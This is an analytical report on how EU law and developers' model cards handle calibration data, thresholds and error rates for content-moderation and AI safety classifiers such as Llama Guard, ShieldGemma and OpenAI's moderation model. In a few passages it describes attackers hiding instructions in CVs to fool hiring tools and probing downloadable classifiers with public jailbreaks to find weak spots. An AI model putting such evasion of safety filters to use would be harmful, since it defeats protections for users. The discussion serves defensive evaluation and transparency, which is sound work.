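Article 10 requires data to be representative for the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 says the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells software for scoring job applications in German can therefore calibrate it only on applications in German. If it advertises the software for the whole EU, that data is no longer enough. The provider still chooses the population but must put that choice in writing, so a customer can check whether its own applicants fall outside it.

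Suppose the company does sell across the EU and sets its cut-off on 10,000 past applications. If it draws them in proportion to each country's population, about 30 will come from Estonia. The sample represents the EU well, but 30 applications are too few to show whether the cut-off works for Estonians. Taking 500 from each country would test that much better, although it would greatly over-represent Estonia and Malta. Either design could satisfy Article 10, which requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, but doesn't specify which properties.

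The Act doesn't mention prevalence here either. A provider could argue that a set in which half the examples are harmful, like the one Jigsaw used for Perspective, is appropriate for choosing a stable cut-off. The argument would be much weaker if the provider also told customers that a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of harm.

The data sets can also meet the standard either individually or in combination, so a provider might argue that broad training data make up for a narrow calibration set. That argument could be reasonable for what the system learns, but the cut-off depends only on the examples used to set it. Du and colleagues' results for Tamil and Swahili show what can go wrong when those examples are all in English.

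Data requirements based on a system's intended purpose do not clearly cover attackers. Applicants who hide instructions in their CVs to fool a hiring tool are misusing it, so data chosen for its intended purpose could leave them out. The Commission's *Article 15* covers attackers separately by requiring resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. A jailbreak detector is intended to catch attackers, so representative data would have to include them, which is difficult when they adapt.

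The provider is the first to judge whether its data meet these rules. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the Omnibus currently foresees outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Other providers assess themselves, and national authorities can check their work later. Technical standards should eventually define "representative" more precisely, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to Article 10. Recital 67, part of the Act's preamble, also lets providers rely on third parties to meet the data rules.

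### Declared accuracy

Providers of high-risk systems must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it, along with the metric, in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum and directs the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. China's standard for generative AI services does set numerical limits.

The Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the declared accuracy. A change of language or a rise in attacks would be an example. The instructions must include results for specific groups of people and information about the validation data only "when appropriate". A customer could therefore receive an accuracy figure of 95% without learning which examples it was measured on.

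Authorities get a fuller account in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to cover the main characteristics of the validation and testing data, the accuracy for specific groups, and the reasons the chosen metrics suit the system. It must also include signed and dated test reports from the people responsible. An inspector could use this file to check whether a company set its cut-off on data from the right population. Researchers and the public have no general right to see the file, but they will be able to read the instructions for many high-risk systems. Annex VIII, in AGORA's copy of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires providers to enter these instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

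### What developers of general-purpose models do instead

Since August 2025, a separate chapter of the Act has applied to the "general-purpose" models behind chatbots. Developers must document these models for the authorities. The required contents, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include information on the data used for training, testing and validation. Developers must describe the data, but Article 10's requirement that data be representative doesn't apply. The duty concerns the model itself, so it may not cover a separate classifier that screens the model's prompts and replies.

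Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because the Act classifies these models as a "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. It lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard and calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks. It also calls for evaluations with external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test environment. This is the closest the code comes to a rule about representative data, and the code sets no error rate for filters.

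Companies that sign the code report their evaluations and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Most of what outsiders know about the calibration of chatbot filters therefore comes from research papers and voluntary documents. The European Union notes that following the code doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, although companies can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

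### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers services that carry what other people post, such as social networks and online marketplaces. Article 15 requires most of them to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by each of the 24 official languages.

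Early reports were hard to compare, so the Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the Commission uses the templates to ask for the "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", and for the method behind the figures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of removals that are correct, and recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of violating items that the system catches. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. They were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Most services report once a year and the largest ones twice.

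Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight large platforms. Most look excellent, but they can't all come from similar samples. If a platform computed its accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ on the same set of items, they reveal the share $v$ of those items that broke the rules. The system misses $v(1-R)$ of the items and wrongly removes $vR(1-P)/P$. Together these errors make up $1-A$, so

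$$v = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}$$

The last column applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
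| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems miss almost half of them. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is right 99.9% of the time.

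TikTok's figures suggest the opposite kind of sample, in which about 964 of every 1,000 items are violations. The system catches 904 of these and misses 60. It also wrongly removes 22 of the 36 harmless items, or 61%. TikTok can't be removing 61% of all harmless videos, so the sample is not a cross-section of what people post. It may consist mostly of videos the system had already flagged. TikTok's 91.8% and Facebook's 100% therefore don't show which company moderates better.

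Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same sample, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged its figures over countries or types of content, or used a different sample for each one. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the February version on 1 April, so the figures may also have changed between versions. Averaging could also distort the shares implied by the other rows.

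The strangest figure is YouTube's recall for users' content, which, taken literally, means that its automated systems removed 3 out of every 2,000 violating items. YouTube may have divided by a much larger population than the other platforms did, perhaps one that includes violations its automated systems never handle. Its recall for advertisements is almost 100%, and Trujillo and colleagues say the gap raises questions about how to interpret both figures.

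### Large and small languages

Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported figures by country instead of language. Trujillo and colleagues say LinkedIn reported figures for 22 languages, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe its figures as being by country.

Snapchat explains that it generally doesn't track the language of posts, or can't because of the type of content. But countries are a poor substitute for languages. Most posts from Ireland are in English, so a filter that failed completely in Irish would hardly change the figure for Ireland. Belgium's figure would mix Dutch, French and German.

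Even a correct breakdown can mislead if the samples are small. Suppose a platform rechecks 1,000 removals in German and 50 in Maltese, and finds that 4% were wrong in both languages. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 5% for German but 0.5% to 14% for Maltese, so the true Maltese rate could be more than three times the reported 4%. Readers need the number of rechecked items to see this, and it would help to know how the platform chose them.

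### When appeals count as the error rate

The DSA doesn't define an error. Agarwal and colleagues, who work for Meta, write that platforms use a variety of labels, including "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". They cite *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025), which examined Instagram's disclosures. Agarwal and colleagues identify three ways to meet the duty as it stands. A platform can have people recheck a sample of its decisions, count the decisions it reversed on appeal, or describe its accuracy in words.

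Counting reversals takes almost no work because platforms already have the records, but it leaves out users who don't appeal. The example below compares two hypothetical languages with the same true error rate, on a platform that reverses every wrongful removal that users appeal.

| | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
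| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 40% | 4% |
| Reversals | 4,000 | 40 |
| Apparent precision | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| True precision | 90% | 90% |

Precision in the smaller language looks almost perfect because few of its speakers appeal. They might not know that they can, or the form might not be in their language. A platform could also improve its apparent precision by rejecting more appeals. These appeals also provide no information about harmful posts that the system left up.

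The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions within the platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Independent appeal bodies have the same limitation because they review only the cases that people bring. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

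Agarwal and colleagues argue that reversals are still useful as a minimum count of errors. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, however many users didn't appeal. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, the reversals would show that it had missed its target, unless more than 36% of them were themselves mistakes or goodwill gestures. The method can't show that a platform met its target, because the number of unappealed errors remains unknown.

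The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report what happened but not to set a target in advance, so at present there is usually no commitment to check their results against. If a platform also calculates its accuracy from appeals, checking that figure against appeals is circular.

Outsiders can't easily check the figures against other records either. The DSA also requires platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports. TikTok reported 259 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database had 169 million. For users' content on YouTube, the figures were 30 million and 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single database entry as fully automated. An outsider therefore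 can't tell which decisions an accuracy figure covers. The differences could come from errors or from different ways of counting, and the data don't show which source is more accurate.

### The case for flexibility

Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to inspect a company's validation data and test reports, while customers will get a declared accuracy figure. Anyone can read the error rates published under the DSA, but they can be almost meaningless without details of the sample. Neither law sets a maximum error rate or specifies which cut-off a company must use. Both let companies choose the examples, although authorities will be able to challenge that choice for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

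There are good reasons not to prescribe everything. The same accuracy target could be trivial for spam and unattainable for sarcasm, and a company could meet it by picking easier examples. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a single mandatory method could lock in a bad one, and think a mix of methods is better as long as each company discloses its own. They also want platforms to publish targets in advance. They acknowledge, however, that companies might set lax targets or redefine the population a target covers. Requiring separate targets for every language and type of content would be a heavy burden, and many categories would have too few cases to measure.

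Trujillo and colleagues would keep some flexibility but define the terms more tightly. They suggest allowing alternatives to the template, such as country figures, under stated conditions. They also suggest having software check each report before publication, which could catch wrong language codes and mathematically impossible combinations of figures, but not a badly chosen sample.

Platforms could also publish the four counts behind each set of figures: violations caught, violations missed, harmless items removed and harmless items left up. Those that recheck a sample must already have these numbers to calculate accuracy, precision and recall. With the counts for each language and a sentence on how the platform drew the sample, readers could see how common violations were in the sample and how uncertain the Maltese figure is. They could also calculate the false-positive rate, which the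 current template doesn't require.

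## What published documentation says about calibration data

European law will not require the developers of most chatbot filters to show that their validation data are representative, so outsiders depend on what those developers choose to publish. This is usually a model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it may fail.

### Model cards and datasheets

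Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). In their template, they ask developers to name the evaluation datasets and explain why they chose them and how they prepared them. They also ask for any decision thresholds, with the reasons for them, and for results broken down by groups of people. One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for Perspective's toxicity model.

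*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and does the same job for a dataset. Its questions include whether the data are a sample of something larger, whether that sample is representative, who collected the data and over what period. The answers for a calibration set would describe the validation distribution almost completely.

A developer can follow the 2019 template without describing the calibration set. The template has sections for training data and evaluation data, but the examples used to set a cut-off may belong to neither. Only the question about thresholds would prompt a developer to describe them, and a developer that publishes no threshold can skip that question.

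### Five classifiers compared

The table below compares the documentation of five safety classifiers. The sources for Llama Guard 4 are Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and Google's *Model Page* describe Google's text classifier. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describe its image classifier. The sources for IBM's classifier are IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, and IBM's guide to the whole model family. OpenAI documents its moderation model in a document for developers, a usage guide and a launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

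| | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma (text) | ShieldGemma 2 (images) | Granite Guardian 4.1 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Test data | In-house set, not described | 4,500 mostly synthetic items, two public datasets | About 1,500 synthetic images, 603 from a public benchmark | Ten public safety tests | Public data, internal multilingual set |
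| Date of test data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Available by September 2024 |
| Languages tested | English and seven others | English | English | English | 40 |
| Share of harmful items | Not stated | 41%, from published counts | 39%, 67% and 32%, by policy | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recommended threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
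| False-positive rate | 3% to 11% | Not stated | 4.1% and 11.3%, for two of three policies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Error rates by group of people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attacks tested | Not stated | Synthetic adversarial prompts | Not stated | Harmful requests from HarmBench | Not stated |
| Advice to users | Test other languages when using images | Adjust the threshold to the use case | Adjust the threshold to the use case | Test any custom criteria | Cut-offs may need recalibration |

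All four developers describe some test data, but none names a calibration set. Two of the classifiers may not have needed one. Llama Guard 4 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and Granite Guardian outputs "yes" or "no", so the default cut-off is the point where one word becomes more likely than the other. That cut-off comes from the training data rather than a deliberate choice, and a user who wants a different one has to read the underlying word probabilities and calibrate them without help.

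### Calibrated to what

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI called the new scores calibrated, meaning that they more accurately represent the probability that an item violates the relevant policy. It didn't name the population on which it had checked the calibration. It also promised that the scores would be much more consistent across future models.

Others have since used the word "calibrated" too. Mozilla.ai, which maintains software that lets developers plug in different guardrails, advertises "calibrated scores" in *OpenAI Moderation*, its page on OpenAI's service. IBM Research promises "calibrated yes/no judgements" when customers write their own criteria. Here "calibrated" probably just means reliable, because a "yes" alone gives no probability to compare with an outcome.

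OpenAI's published results can't fill the gap. For each category of harm, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all detection rates. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the share of test items that are harmful, and a classifier that scores items at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to that share. OpenAI reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The 0.637 would be a strong result if 2% of the test items were threatening harassment, but a poor one if half were.

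It is also hard to tell exactly which items these were. OpenAI's document links to a public dataset of 1,680 examples. According to *ShieldGemma*, that dataset has labels for eight categories, but OpenAI gives results for 13. OpenAI must have added labels or data for at least the other five, which include advice on breaking the law, but it doesn't explain how. It also trains and tests the model on both public and production data, but the document has no results for the production data.

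### Thresholds left to the user

Google publishes the formula that turns ShieldGemma's output into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word, $T$ is a temperature, and $\alpha$ pulls every score toward 0.5. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the settings behind Google's results for text, the score is 0.75. Raising $T$ to 2 lowers it to 0.63, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.70. A customer who borrows another company's cut-off therefore needs that company's settings too. *ShieldGemma 2* gives the same formula but not the values used for images.

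The text results are also "optimal F1" scores, meaning the best F1 that any cut-off could achieve on the test. The best cut-off may differ across the four test sets, and finding it requires the correct labels, which an operator doesn't have for live traffic. Google doesn't publish the cut-offs it found. For the image model, it reports that using the plain "Yes" or "No" output instead lowered F1 by only 0.8%. It doesn't give the same comparison for text, where the effect could be larger, given how widely the best cut-off varied between datasets in Fomin's tests.

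Someone still has to choose a threshold. In Mozilla.ai's software, the default for the ShieldGemma classifier is 0.5. Google advised its customers to adjust the threshold to their use case, but a developer who installs Mozilla.ai's package and keeps the default has skipped that step, probably without noticing.

### What the share of harmful items reveals

Google's card for ShieldGemma 2 has a detail that the other cards lack, the share of harmful images in each part of the internal test. With it, a reader can work out the false-positive rate, which Google doesn't report for that test. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful images, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, then

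$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

The last two columns of this table are calculated from Google's figures.

| Policy | Harmful images in test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of images were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 39% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Dangerous content | 67% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Violence and gore | 32% | 80.3% | 90.4% | 10.4% | 8% |

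ShieldGemma 2 flags harmless images about equally often under its policies for dangerous and sexual content. Its measured precision is much higher on dangerous content because two-thirds of the test set was dangerous. On a service where one image in 100 is dangerous, about nine in ten flags would be wrong if ordinary images were as hard to classify as the harmless ones in the test. Ordinary images are probably easier, since Google generated its test images with a system built to explore the policy, so the real share of wrong flags should be lower.

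A high share of harmful images also flatters weak classifiers. *ShieldGemma 2* credits LlavaGuard, an older image classifier running under its original policy, with an F1 of 80.3% on dangerous content, from 67.0% precision and 100% recall. Flagging every image would give the same result. (Google's card lists LlavaGuard's F1 on the same test as 55.7%, with no explanation for the difference.)

Google had the opposite problem with an outside benchmark, UnsafeBench. After its researchers relabelled 603 of the benchmark's images under Google's own policies, few harmful images remained in two of the three categories. They therefore reported false-positive rates for those two categories, and added that ShieldGemma 2 caught 100% of the dangerous images while two other models caught 80%. A result of exactly 80% is possible with as few as five images, in which case ShieldGemma 2 would have caught only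 one more than the other models.

For the text model, the paper reports that 2,671 of 4,500 items were harmless and explains how the items were chosen. An algorithm favoured examples on which an earlier Google model was least certain and kept only a minority of the easy ones. This is an efficient way to collect training data, but Google took its test set from the same selection, so the test is unusually hard and has an unusually high share of harmful items. The model page omits this and says only that the evaluation data "might not be representative of real-world scenarios".

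Meta doesn't publish the share for Llama Guard 4, but a reader can estimate it. The card gives a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate $f$ of 11% and a third figure of 61%, evidently F1, for English. If all three came from one set of items, then

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{F_1 \times f}{2R - F_1(1+R)}$$

which makes about 16% of the English items harmful. The same calculation gives about 10% for the other languages. These are rough estimates, because Meta averaged the English figures over 13 categories of harm, weighting each equally. With equal weights, defamation counts as much as violent crime, however rarely users ask about either.

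### Averages over languages

Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English but an average of 43% across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The average would be the same if it caught 43% in every language or 48% in six of them and 13% in Thai, so an operator in Bangkok can't tell from the model card how well it works in Thai. For images, Meta advises using only English text and expects developers to do their own tests in any other language.

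OpenAI tested 40 languages and reported large gains in several, including a 5.6-fold improvement in Bengali. But the older model might have scored so low in Bengali that the new one still does worse in it than in English. The announcement lists ten languages in which the new model beats the old model's English performance, and Bengali isn't one of them.

IBM states that it trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. This disclosure is useful because a customer with Spanish-speaking users then knows it has to run its own tests. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have since filled part of this gap with GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets with tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and earlier Granite Guardian models took the top three places, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

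Perspective's documentation was in some ways better than any of these, but it still left out basic facts. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which the published documentation didn't mention. A publisher that calibrated on short comments would not have learned from the documentation that an insult past that limit in a longer comment couldn't affect the score. They also cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A single figure for overall performance would not show this difference.

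### Newer reporting standards

Recent standards for AI evaluations call for more detail, but they are mostly meant for language models, not the classifiers that guard them. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how its questions were written and graded, and how the results compare with a baseline. Applying the part on threats to a classifier would push a developer to explain which attackers its harmful examples represent. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers setting a test's objective, choosing a benchmark to match, and reporting the results. A developer that addressed those points for its classifier's cut-off would have to explain why it used, for example,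 Dolly rather than its own traffic.

Neither document has a field for the dataset used to set a threshold, so a developer could comply with both without disclosing it. Tehabsim and colleagues come closer to covering this, since they want evaluations of jailbreak detectors to report the calibration distribution. They also argue that calibration data are part of a detector's security configuration, which would mean recording changes to them as carefully as changes to the software.

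Hartmann and colleagues ask for something similar from any successor to Perspective, including fixed version numbers, separate results for each language and a description of the annotators. They point to EleutherAI's evaluation software as an example, where contributors raise a task's version number whenever they make a breaking change and record the date and the reason. The name of OpenAI's moderation service ends in "latest", and the model behind it can change while the name stays the same. Users of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can also rewrite the policy in the prompt, which can shift every score even if the model hasn't changed.

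### Whether developers fill in the cards and others use them

In a 2024 study, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those least often filled in. A calibration choice would most likely appear in a card's evaluation section. The study covered models of every kind, so it doesn't show how cards for safety classifiers compare.

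A completed field can also be uninformative. On the card for a guard model based on Llama 3.1, NVIDIA (2025) gives the "Deployment Geography" as "Global". A customer learns that NVIDIA doesn't restrict where people use the model, but not whether its cut-off works in any particular country.

General rankings of openness don't help much either. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises the company's first place in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models. IBM is fairly open about Granite Guardian, and names its public benchmarks and the firm that supplied its annotators. But it reports the benchmark results as F1 scores, without false-positive rates. One of the best scores, 1.00, is for SimpleSafetyTests, which contains no harmless prompts that the model could flag by mistake.

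There is some evidence that people read model cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and saw a moderate association with more downloads. More downloads don't show that people check a model's threshold, though. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* suggests a more practical approach. Its table of benchmark results has columns for the dataset's revision, the threshold, the source of the figure and possible contamination of the test, so readers can easily see when the threshold column is blank.

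### Attackers and private data

Detailed documentation could help attackers. If a developer published that its detector caught 96% of one family of jailbreaks and 0.2% of another, an attacker would know which to try. But anyone can download Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Granite Guardian and privately test every public jailbreak on it, so withholding the figures for those models protects very little. Withholding them protects a hosted classifier more, because the operator can notice an attacker's test prompts and close the account. Its developer could still publish the detection rate for the jailbreak family it catches least often, without naming that family.

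The objection hardly applies to the harmless half of the data. An attacker gains little from learning that a company set its cut-off on 10,000 English customer-service messages from May, but a customer that runs a Spanish medical helpline learns that it should test the classifier before switching it on. A company can describe its data this way without releasing any examples. Google did roughly this for its Gemini probes, publishing the kinds of data it had used but not the prompts.

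User privacy is a better reason to withhold the examples themselves. A conversation about self-harm can sometimes identify its writer even after names are removed. Totals can also identify people if the groups are small enough, such as a table row for three Maltese speakers who discussed suicide, but a developer can merge or omit such rows.

When Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores, they released record identifiers and scores without the texts, which researchers can fetch from the original datasets. This method has drawbacks, since some of the original posts have disappeared and the identifiers can still lead to the ones that remain. It also works only for text that is already available elsewhere, because outsiders can't use an identifier to retrieve a private chat. Hartmann and colleagues add that fuller documentation creates new personal data, because describing annotators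 requires collecting details about them.

If the calibration set contains private conversations, an auditor could inspect it on the developer's own computers and publish a short opinion on whether the public description is accurate. The public would then have to trust the auditor's independence, and an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The public description would also have to be specific, because an auditor could not confirm or refute a claim as vague as "tested on diverse real-world data."

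### A sample calibration statement

The statement below is an illustration, and its classifier and figures are all invented. It contains no user's text and names no attack. A developer that had calibrated its classifier carefully would already have all the figures needed for a statement like this.

- Classifier: ExampleGuard 2.1, which screens single prompts to a general-purpose chatbot for requests for help with violence.
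- Harmless examples: 12,800 prompts from consenting users, August 2026, in English (70%), Spanish (20%) and Hindi (10%). We drew 12,813 at random, and three trained reviewers removed 13 harmful ones.
- Threshold: 0.83 for all languages, chosen to flag 0.5% of the harmless examples. The score is not a probability.
- Test on 12,800 new harmless prompts, September 2026: 0.6% flagged overall, with 0.5% in English, 0.6% in Spanish and 1.3% in Hindi (95% range for Hindi: 0.8% to 2.1%).
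- Attacks: 600 prompts from six published jailbreak families. We detected 91% of the best-covered family and 38% of the worst. Nobody adapted the attacks to this classifier.
- Expected precision: about one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in our traffic. If the classifier catches 70% of those, about one flag in ten will be correct.
- Not covered: other languages, uploaded files, long conversations, business accounts and users who did not consent.
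- Recalibrate after any model update, before adding a language, or if a monthly check finds that more than 1% of harmless prompts are flagged.
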